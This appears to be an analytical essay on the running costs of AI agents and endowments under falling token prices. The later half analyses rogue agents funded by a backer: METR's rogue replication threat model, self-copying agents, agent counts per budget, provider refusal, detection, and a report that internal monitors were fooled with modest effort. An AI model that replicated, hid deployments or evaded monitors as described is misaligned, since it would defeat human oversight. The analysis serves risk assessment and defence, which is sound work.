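If model prices keep falling, most of the cost of running an agent comes in its first year or two. A backer who pays monthly has to cover those expensive early bills, but later ones could be small enough for almost anyone to pay. If a backer sets money aside once, it tends either to run out early or to last for many years. An endowment of $10,000 for an agent that costs $1,000 a month could last ten months or more than ten years, depending on how fast prices fall and how often the agent changes models.

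### The monthly contribution

If a token bill falls k-fold a year, the time it takes to reach a target is:

years = ln(opening bill ÷ target bill) ÷ ln k

If the price falls by a factor of k each year, a 60-fold fall from $6,000 a month to $100 takes ln 60 ÷ ln k years. The table uses the low, middle and high annual rates for a fixed level of ability.

| Monthly token bill | 2-fold a year | 5-fold a year | 13-fold a year |
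|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| After one year | $3,000 | $1,200 | $462 |
| After two years | $1,500 | $240 | $36 |
| After three years | $750 | $48 | $3 |
| **Time to reach $100** | **5.9 years** | **2.5 years** | **1.6 years** |

The backer also pays the floor cost of about $10 a month, so the total can't fall much further once the token bill is this small.

A backer may be able to avoid some of the wait for lower prices by choosing a cheaper model at the start. If DeepSeek's own benchmarks are a fair guide to agent work, a backer could switch from Claude Opus 5 to DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and cut the nonstop workload's bill from $6,150 a month to $103. But a backer who starts at $103 already has that saving and shouldn't count on another like it soon.

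If token prices keep falling at a steady rate, the monthly bills add up to a finite total even if the agent runs forever. For an agent that starts at $6,000 a month, that total is about $104,000 if prices fall 2-fold a year, $45,000 if they fall 5-fold and $28,000 if they fall 13-fold. At the 5-fold rate, 80% of the total is due in the first year.

### How long an endowment lasts

The same sum shows how much an endowment has to cover. Suppose an agent's tokens cost a dollars a year at the opening price, and the price falls k-fold a year. With λ = ln k, the token bill after t years is running at a × e^(−λt) dollars a year. Adding up that bill from the start to year T gives (a/λ)(1 − e^(−λT)). The floor cost, f dollars a year, adds fT. An endowment E therefore lasts until:

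(a/λ)(1 − e^(−λT)) + fT = E

However large T becomes, the token part never exceeds a/λ. Without a floor cost, an endowment of at least a/λ would never run out. That is 17 months of the opening bill at 2-fold, seven and a half months at 5-fold and under five months at 13-fold. In dollars, the endowment needed to cover all future token bills is:

| Opening token bill, per month | 2-fold a year | 5-fold a year | 13-fold a year |
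|---|---|---|---|
| $5,340 (nonstop, Claude Fable 5.2) | $92,400 | $39,800 | $25,000 |
| $980 (the example below) | $17,000 | $7,300 | $4,600 |
| $103 (nonstop, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash) | $1,800 | $770 | $480 |

With a floor cost, every endowment eventually runs out unless it earns interest. If E is well above a/λ, the total of all future token bills, the remainder covers the floor cost and the endowment lasts roughly (E − a/λ) ÷ f.

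The example here is an endowment of $10,000 for an agent that costs $1,000 a month, of which $20 is floor cost. Some real agents cost about this much. *What our AI agents actually cost (with receipts)*, a newsletter issue from early 2026, itemises one week's spending on eight agents that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They cost $1,154.52 in total, and the most expensive, which did engineering work, cost $261.02, or about $1,130 a month. Less active agents cost far less. SaaStr, which publishes advice for software companies, paid $254 in a month for two business agents that ran only when they had work. That is close to the $246 that two agents on the light workload would cost at Opus 5's September prices.

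In the example, a is $11,760 a year and f is $240. The last column adds interest at an assumed 4% a year.

| Yearly change in token bill | Runway | Runway with 4% interest |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 8 months | 8 months |
| No change | 10 months | 10 months |
| Falls 2-fold | 15 months | 15 months |
| Falls 5-fold | 11 years | 16 years |
| Falls 13-fold | over 22 years | 61 years |

The jump between 2-fold and 5-fold comes from the threshold. At 2-fold, the token bills alone would eventually total $17,000, so the money runs out while tokens are still expensive. At 5-fold, they total $7,300. The agent spends $6,090 in its first year and $1,410 in its second, and the remaining $2,500 pays for nine more years at little more than the cost of a server.

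The 11-year figure depends mostly on how prices fall in the first two or three years. After about two and a half years at the 5-fold rate, tokens cost less than the floor, so further price cuts save little. The money would last nine years if prices stopped falling after three years, five and a half if they stopped after two, and two and a half if they stopped after one.

For the same reason, a rapid early fall in prices helps a great deal. If the price of a year-old ability followed the slowing pattern that Roodman and Bye found, it would fall about 9-fold in the next 12 months and 4.7-fold a year after that. The $10,000 would then last almost 21 years, close to the result for a constant 13-fold annual fall.

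A backer can also reduce early spending directly. With 5-fold price cuts, an agent that worked at half pace for its first year would save about $2,900, enough to pay the floor cost for another 12 years. Choosing a cheaper model would reduce spending even more. Running the nonstop workload on V4.1-Flash costs about $113 a month, including a $10 floor, so $10,000 would last more than seven years even without price cuts.

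### Interest and the floor cost

If the unspent money earns interest at a yearly rate r, the formula becomes:

(a/(λ + r))(1 − e^(−(λ + r)T)) + (f/r)(1 − e^(−rT)) = E

Interest makes almost no difference to an endowment that runs out within two years, because the money is spent before it can earn much. It matters when a small balance has to cover the floor cost for decades. An endowment of at least a/(λ + r) + f/r never runs out. With a 13-fold price decline and 4% interest, that minimum is about $10,500, so adding $500 to the endowment in the example would make it last indefinitely instead of 61 years.

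That result assumes that the floor cost never rises. A 4% annual rise would cancel most of the benefit of interest, leaving a runway of about 12 years at 5-fold and 23 at 13-fold. Hosting prices can also jump, and a rise like Hetzner's 38% in June would cut the 11-year runway (without interest) to eight years if it came at the start. A backer planning for a long runway would gain more from a cheaper server, since halving the floor cost to $10 a month nearly doubles the runway to 22 years.

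### Prices fall in steps

In practice, nearly all of the saving comes from switching models, although the formula assumes that the agent's bill falls a little every day. Zhu found that prices for models already on sale fell 7% a year, which would add only about ten days to the runway of an agent that never switched.

Switching too rarely can waste most of the benefit of falling prices. The table uses the same $10,000 example, without interest, and assumes that the agent pays the market price at each switch and keeps paying it until the next.

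| Time between switches | Runway at 5-fold | Runway at 13-fold |
|---|---|---|
| None (the formula) | 11 years | over 22 years |
| Three months | 4.7 years | 16 years |
| Six months | 18 months | 7.8 years |
| One year | 10 months | 10 months |

An agent that plans to switch models once a year never reaches its first switch, because at the opening price the endowment runs out in ten months. At 5-fold, switching every six months isn't enough either. The money lasts years only if the agent switches every few months, which may not be possible because suitable models arrive irregularly.

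A backer therefore needs to be free to switch providers. Martindale (2026), in *The price of AI is crashing*, argues that subscriptions and loyalty to one vendor have limited appeal when prices fall this fast. A scaffold that works with several providers' models is useful for the same reason.

### Prepaid credits

A backer can't endow an agent for more than a year by prepaying OpenAI or Anthropic, because the credits expire. OpenAI requires new API accounts to buy credits in advance. These expire after one year and can't be extended, according to OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing*. For credits bought in Japan after 13 November 2026, the limit is 180 days. Anthropic's *Credit Terms* also set a one-year limit, and customers lose any remaining credits if they close their account. Neither company normally gives refunds.

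If the backer in the example put the whole $10,000 into one-year credits and paid for the server separately, about $4,200 would expire unused with a 5-fold fall in prices, and about $5,800 with a 13-fold fall. Faster price falls make a large advance purchase worse because the agent uses less of the credit before it expires. The agent would also have to find its savings among that provider's own models.

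OpenAI has also limited the size of such a purchase. An earlier version of its help page describes a maximum balance that depends on the customer's "trust tier", which is based on payment history and past usage. A backer can't pass on leftover credits, because OpenAI's *Service Credit Terms* prohibit gifts, sales and transfers. The terms also state that the balance is not a bank account. In the forum thread *Expired Credits Are Unacceptable and Bad Customer Policy*, a support reply to a customer whose credits had lapsed confirms that OpenAI sends no warning before credits expire.

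It makes more sense to keep the endowment as money and buy credits in small amounts. Both companies can charge a payment card automatically when the balance falls below a chosen level, and Anthropic bills some organisations monthly, after use. These arrangements avoid expired credits, but the agent stops if the card fails or the provider closes the account, even if the endowment still has money.

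### Rents, contracts and withdrawn models

A backer who rents a GPU for an agent may face rising bills. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks posted prices at 75 providers. The median on-demand price for the newest group of GPUs, which includes the B200, B300 and RTX 5090, rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, an average of 57% a year. The median for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The mix of listings changes each month, so some of the increase may come from more expensive GPUs entering the newest group.

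In May 2026, Sarı reported that prices for the newest group had roughly doubled over the previous year, so the doubling in the endowment example is severe but realistic. The increase may not last, because in late November The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply in the preceding weeks.

A backer's bill can stay flat or fall while rents rise if better models let the agent move to a smaller machine. If rents doubled every year but the computing needed for the agent's work fell 3.2-fold, about the rate that Gundlach and colleagues' data imply for improvements in algorithms, the bill would fall 1.6-fold a year. The $10,000 would then last nearly 13 months instead of eight. These savings would come in steps, because most providers don't rent out fractions of a GPU.

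Contracts fix the rent, and SemiAnalysis tracks terms of up to five years. In the example, a one-year contract at the opening price would cost $12,000 including the floor. Renting on demand would cost about $17,200 over the year if rents doubled, and about $10,700 if they fell at the rate of Sarı's oldest group. A contract is a good hedge against a shortage, but a long one commits the backer to a machine that the agent may no longer need. A backer with $10,000 may also be unable to buy the one-year contract if the provider wants the full year's rent in advance.

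A backer also has to switch models when a developer withdraws the closed model the agent runs on, and the replacement may cost more or need changes to the scaffold. An open-weight model stays available as long as someone keeps the files and has hardware to run them, but hosting it alone could cost the backer far more than using the API that shut down.

### A sum that changes in value

The threshold makes a volatile endowment especially risky. Suppose the backer holds the $10,000 in cryptocurrency and it loses half its value on the first day. At 5-fold, the runway drops from 11 years to eight months, because the remaining $5,000 can't cover the full $7,300 in token bills. Even at 13-fold, it would last less than two years. If the endowment doubled in value instead, it would last about 53 years at 5-fold.

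A crash matters much less once the expensive period is over. A backer could remove most of the risk by converting enough of the endowment into ordinary currency at the start to cover the first two years of bills, about $7,500 at 5-fold. Only a quarter of the endowment would then be exposed to the market.

### Always using the newest model

None of the long runways apply to an agent that always upgrades. If the example's token bill tripled each year, which is the low end of Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for record-holding models, the money would run out in seven months.

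That is probably too pessimistic for an agent that is already busy all day, because its token use has less room to grow than the reasoning on a benchmark question. The price per token of the leading models matters more, and it sometimes falls, as it did between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Still, a backer who wants the newest model every year should budget for a flat bill rather than a falling one. At a flat $5,350 a month, including the floor, $10,000 would pay for about eight weeks of the nonstop workload on Claude Fable 5.2.

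### The AI Village's budget

The AI Village is an agent project with published costs. Sage, a US charity, has run it every weekday since April 2025. Each agent has its own computer, and the agents share a group chat in which they work towards goals such as raising money or organising an event. They control their computers partly by looking at screenshots. After about 40 actions, an agent writes down what it wants to remember and starts a new session, which keeps its context fairly short.

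The AI Village began with four agents working two hours a day. In *My pitch for the AI Village*, Kokotajlo (2025) put the cost of running all four continuously at $400,000 a year, or $8,330 a month for each agent. Kokotajlo had suggested the project to Sage and was asking others to fund it. Sage's own estimate was higher. In a 2025 funding application, *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*, AI Digest asked for an extra $500,000 a year to run the Village around the clock.

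By 2026 the AI Village had more than 15 agents and cost about $10,000 a month in computing and infrastructure, according to its FAQ. One answer in the FAQ gives the running time as 20 hours a week and another gives it as 40, probably because Sage raised the hours without updating every answer. The table shows the cost for 15 agents at both running times.

| Estimate | Agent-hours a month | Cost per agent-hour | One agent running nonstop, per month |
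|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2025 | 2,920 | $11.42 | $8,330 |
| AI Village, 20 hours a week | 1,300 | $7.69 | $5,620 |
| AI Village, 40 hours a week | 2,600 | $3.85 | $2,810 |

All three figures are of the same order of magnitude as the $6,150 that the nonstop workload costs at Opus 5's September prices, although the Village's agents do quite different work from coding agents.

The cost per agent-hour fell 1.5-fold to 3-fold in roughly a year, even though Sage adds every new frontier model. This is weak evidence of how the cost of the newest models changes, because Kokotajlo's figure was a round estimate and the 2026 average includes older, cheaper models, which Sage usually keeps running until their developers shut them down. The total bill did not fall, because Sage used the savings and new funding to run more agents for longer. Running time rose to three hours a day in July 2025 and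 four in October, according to AI Digest's history of the project. By August 2026 the Village had 27 agents working eight hours a day, according to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

Kokotajlo imagined the four original agents running continuously for three years, which would cost $1.2 million at flat prices. If Sage had kept the agents at their 2025 level of ability and changed models as prices fell, the token bill under the formula would be about $505,000 if prices fell 2-fold a year, $247,000 at 5-fold and $156,000 at 13-fold. At 5-fold, an endowment for three years is almost the same size as one for ten, apart from the floor cost. But agents frozen at that level would have been of little use to a project meant to show what current AI can do.

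The Village's floor cost is also far higher than the cost of a server, because the project needs staff to maintain the software, set the goals and approve the agents' requests to contact anyone outside the project. Mira, a reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, expected the cost of finished agent work in general to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year, because that cost includes checking and human approval.

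The smallest of the three budgets in Sage's 2025 application was $800,000 for 12 months. Only $50,000 of that was for model use, including demonstrations other than the Village. If the other $750,000 is the floor cost, a 13-fold annual fall in model prices would make the $800,000 last about two weeks longer.

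## Does running cost limit a rogue agent that a person pays for?

Running cost hardly limits a single rogue agent (one outside its developer's control) if someone is willing to pay for it, but it does limit how many agents that person can support. An agent that works nonstop on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash costs about $113 a month, including a server. A thousand would cost about $1.4 million a year, and a million about $1.4 billion.

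### METR's threat model

The main published analysis is METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024). It concerns agents that earn money, buy computing with it and start more copies of themselves. METR measured the size of such a population in human-equivalents, where one human-equivalent is enough hardware to do the work of one person. The number of human-equivalents a population can run is its income divided by the hardware cost of each.

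METR looked for a barrier that would keep the number of rogue agents small and found no decisive one. It estimated that capturing 5% of one existing fraud market would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and it doubted that hardware sellers or the authorities could reliably stop the agents from multiplying. At December 2026 prices, $200 million a year would pay for about 147,000 nonstop agents on V4.1-Flash, or 3,100 on Claude Fable 5.2. These counts are hard to convert into an equivalent number of people, because an agent may work faster than a person and still fail at things the person could do.

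The hardware needed for each agent also changes quickly. In the AA-AgentPerf test, the H200, a leading GPU in 2024, could serve 1.4 agents, while the newer GB300 could serve 57.5. A 2024 estimate of how many agents a given number of chips can run could therefore be far too low.

METR nevertheless gave rogue replication a lower priority than other threats. This is consistent with the view that a rogue population would be hard to eliminate, since such a population may still be unable to do catastrophic damage. Rogue agents would have much less computing power than the leading developers, and they would have to use some of it to survive.

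An agent with a backer doesn't need to earn money, which is the step METR's scenario depends on most. But the growth in that scenario also comes from earnings. An agent with a fixed allowance can't get more computing power by copying itself.

### What METR and others have published since

METR considered the threat again in November 2025, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It treated rogue replication as one of two main precursors to an AI takeover, along with AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast. It defined rogue replication as an agent's ability to get and keep the resources it needs to operate independently of humans, and to evade attempts to shut those resources down.

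METR judged that agents developed over the following six months were unlikely to manage this. The model had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, and METR's worst-case projection for April 2026 was under 13.5 hours. Agents also did worse in real settings than on benchmarks. Some that could solve hour-long programming tasks made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. METR expected agents to fail more often than not at, for example, setting up a model server that keeps working when hardware fails, which an agent hosting its own model would need.

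These doubts were about ability, which has grown a great deal since. In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of 11.3 hours if attempts to cheat counted as failures, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered neither figure robust. It still thought that current models' limited capability did more than their alignment to limit the risk of a catastrophic loss of control. By November, the newest models could finish tasks that take a person about a week.

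METR also studied agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the result. METR thought it plausible that these agents could start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without anyone knowing about it or allowing it, and that they might have a reason to. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. Such agents would use their company's computers, so running costs would not limit them until they had to run somewhere else.

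The March 2026 essay *Personality Self-Replicators* is closer to the case of an agent that a person pays for. It discusses agents such as those built on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. Each agent consists of about 50 KB of text files and calls a commercial model for everything else, so it can copy itself to another server without stealing or hosting a model. The essay credits RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK's AI Security Institute published in April 2025, with describing this possibility first.

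Copying the files costs almost nothing, but every copy needs its own tokens. A reader who runs an OpenClaw agent objected that an effective agent needs a frontier model with a long context, which is expensive. This objection was stronger in March than in December, when V4.1-Flash probably offered enough ability for about $100 a month.

Another reader imagined an agent that has enough money for 500 million tokens and can give it all to one copy of itself or split it among a hundred. On the nonstop workload, a single copy could run for almost two days, while each of the hundred would run out after 28 minutes. On the light workload, the single copy would last about 97 days and each of the hundred about one day. Splitting the money protects the group if one copy loses its share, but it leaves each copy very little time to find more.

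### How many agents a budget supports

The number of agents that a monthly budget can support is:

agents = monthly budget ÷ (token bill + floor cost)

The table uses V4.1-Flash as the cheap model and Claude Fable 5.2 as the top one. It assumes a $10 floor cost per agent and counts only agents the budget fully covers.

| Monthly budget | V4.1-Flash, nonstop | V4.1-Flash, light | Fable 5.2, nonstop | Fable 5.2, light |
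|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| $1,000 | 8 | 82 | 0 | 8 |
| $10,000 | 88 | 828 | 1 | 85 |
| $1 million | 8,800 | 82,800 | 186 | 8,500 |

**A household** could easily afford one agent on V4.1-Flash, the cheap model. About $100 a month would keep it working for about 21 hours a day. That is less than 2% of the roughly $6,500 the average American household spends each month, and the same price as the cheaper ChatGPT Pro plan. Running an agent nonstop on Fable 5.2 would take more than 80% of that household's spending, so most people couldn't afford it, but a wealthy household could.

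Small projects already spend sums like these. *Observatory Agent Phenomenology* (2026), a project with three active agents, estimated its Anthropic charges on its cost page at $3 to $4 a day in May, or about $90 to $120 a month. The charges had been about $30 a day before the project reviewed its spending and switched from Anthropic's Opus models to the cheaper Sonnet. Its agents are mostly idle, with seven scheduled runs a day and an hourly check. The project also uses some Google models at no daily cost.

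A small charity could pay to run dozens of agents on a cheap model. Sage, the charity that runs the AI Village, spent about $10,000 a month on computing in 2026, enough to run 88 agents nonstop on V4.1-Flash but only one on Fable 5.2.

Only a company or a very rich person could afford the million dollars a month in the last row, which is the combined salary of a hundred employees who each earn $120,000 a year. Hosting an open-weight model would make little difference. At the estimated $88 to $138 a month per agent on busy GB300s, the same money would support about 7,200 to 11,400 agents.

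The same budget could support several times as many light agents on V4.1-Flash if they shared servers, because the server accounts for most of their cost. A dozen scaffolds of the size Railway describes would fit on a 4 GB server. With three such servers, $100 a month would support 33 light agents instead of eight.

If token prices fell 5-fold a year, the token bill for a thousand nonstop V4.1-Flash agents would drop from $103,000 a month to about $4,100 in two years. Their separate servers would still cost $10,000 a month, bringing the total to about $14,000, which a small organisation could afford. Running cost therefore limits the number of agents at present prices, but that limit could weaken quickly.

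Running cost limits how many agents one backer can pay for, but a large population of agents does not need a rich backer if it has many sponsors. If a thousand people each sponsored one agent, each would pay $113 a month, the same as a lone sponsor would pay for one agent. Tens of millions of households could afford that. Whether the agents could find enough sponsors is a separate question.

### Could sellers of computing refuse the money?

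An agent that pays for its model every month depends on companies that can stop serving it. *Personality Self-Replicators* lists hosting companies, model providers and payment services among those that could intervene, and recommends that they plan for it.

Refusing to serve a rogue agent would work best for the strongest models because few companies sell them. Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 to developers on its own platform, through marketplaces and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A handful of sellers could therefore cut off an agent that relies on it. V4.1-Flash has many more hosts, so a refusal by one has little effect unless the others refuse too.

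It is hard to know whom to refuse, because a backer with a valid payment card looks like any other customer and a single agent looks like any other program that calls a model. An identity check establishes who is paying but not what the agent is doing. Tracing the payment is still more useful when an agent has a backer than when it earns its own money, because it leads to a person whom the authorities can question or hold responsible.

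If no provider would sell tokens to the agent, running it would also cost more. The cheapest machine that could hold a model near the required level would be a $10,800 Mac Studio, which costs about $333 a month over three years. Many private individuals could still afford one. Machines for a thousand agents would cost $10.8 million up front, compared with $113,000 for the first month through an API. Cutting off paid access would therefore do much more to limit a population of agents than to stop a single one.

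### Are more agents easier to find?

A large population of agents leaves more evidence than a single agent. The 8,800 nonstop agents that a million dollars a month could support would use about 68 trillion tokens a month, more than a tenth of all agentic traffic on OpenRouter in October 2026. One agent would account for about a 75,000th of that traffic. Large purchases of computing also attract attention from sellers, tax authorities and the police, and someone has to explain where the money came from.

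The usual reply is that a population of rogue agents can consist of many small, separate groups, so that finding one does not expose the rest. This makes the population hard to eliminate completely, but it is a weaker argument against the claim that authorities could keep it small. Even people who expect some rogue agents to survive a serious effort to stop them often accept that governments could shut them out of most of the world's computing supply.

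METR's study of AI companies supports the idea that larger rogue deployments are harder to hide, since the agents at those companies could plausibly start a small one but not conceal a large one. But a company investigating its own machines has advantages that the police lack, because it owns the computers, keeps the logs and can switch everything off.

Incomplete efforts to stop rogue agents could backfire if the agents copy and modify themselves. A reader of *Personality Self-Replicators* compared this to antibiotic resistance, where a treatment that kills most of the bacteria leaves the hardiest to multiply. The comparison depends on agents varying and spreading, so it doesn't apply when a backer pays for one unchanging agent.

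### Would a cheap agent fall too far behind to matter?

An agent whose capability stays fixed gets cheaper to run each year, but it also becomes less able to compete with newer agents.

A backer can slow this decline by moving to each new open-weight model, but the best of them are not the cheapest. On the nonstop workload, Kimi K3's token bill is about 36 times that of V4.1-Flash. Keeping up also depends on how many agents the backer can run. By Epoch AI's estimate, the world's new AI chips could run about 215,000 agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro for every one of the 8,800 in the table.

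This is a strong argument against the idea that a sponsored population of rogue agents could outgrow the leading developers, who have far more computing and are improving their own models. It would be weaker if those developers agreed to slow down, because rogue agents would not be party to the agreement. Anyone able to enforce such an agreement could probably restrict rogue agents too, though perhaps less thoroughly, since inspectors can visit the employees and offices of a human research project.

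An agent can also do harm without keeping up with newer models. *Personality Self-Replicators* compares the agents it describes to computer viruses, which do not threaten civilisation but cause large losses of money, time and trust. An agent that could run a scam or flood a website with spam in 2026 would keep that ability when better models appeared, though its targets might acquire better defences.

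### Who gains more from cheap computing?

Defenders buy tokens at the same prices, usually with larger budgets. A provider that had V4.1-Flash check everything new that a nonstop agent reads and writes would pay about $44 a month at DeepSeek's prices, not counting the monitor's output. That would add less than 1% to the cost of an agent on Fable 5.2, but more than 40% to the token bill of an agent on V4.1-Flash. Thorough monitoring is therefore hard to justify commercially for the cheap models, which are the ones most backers could afford.

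The provider would have to monitor all its customers to find the few rogue agents, though it could check a sample first and look more closely at anything suspicious. The monitors would also have to be good enough to catch those agents. METR found that AI companies' internal monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. One of its researchers spent several weeks at Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, which are the equivalent of a model's written reasoning.

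### Would anyone pay, and could the agent stay online?

Anyone who can spend $113 a month on an agent could back a rogue one, but few of them would want to. There is some evidence of interest. OpenClaw became the most popular software project on GitHub, and one reader of *Personality Self-Replicators*, who saw little practical benefit in it relative to the risks, attributed its appeal to people's fascination with having a "pet gremlin". The essay itself mentions a developer who wants to create self-replicating agents and release them. But most OpenClaw users are paying for an assistant that they expect to obey them.

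Profit could be a more common motive than sympathy. A nonstop agent on V4.1-Flash covers its costs if it earns 15 cents an hour, and one on Fable 5.2 if it earns $7.33. A backer whose agent earned more than that would have a reason to pay for another, and household budgets would no longer limit the number of agents. Many people have tried to get agents to support themselves. *Personality Self-Replicators* reports that many of these attempts fail and some succeed, but warns that real earnings are very hard to distinguish from hype.

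Staying online depends on ability and other people's responses as well as money. A backer can help by opening accounts, paying invoices and replacing broken machines, so a sponsored agent needs less ability than METR's definition of rogue replication requires. METR's 2025 doubts about whether agents could acquire and maintain their own resources therefore apply less to a sponsored agent, but its doubts about whether they could defend those resources still apply. If prices stayed flat, $10,000 would keep a V4.1-Flash agent running for more than seven years, but the agent would depend on one person, who could lose interest or be arrested long before the money ran out.
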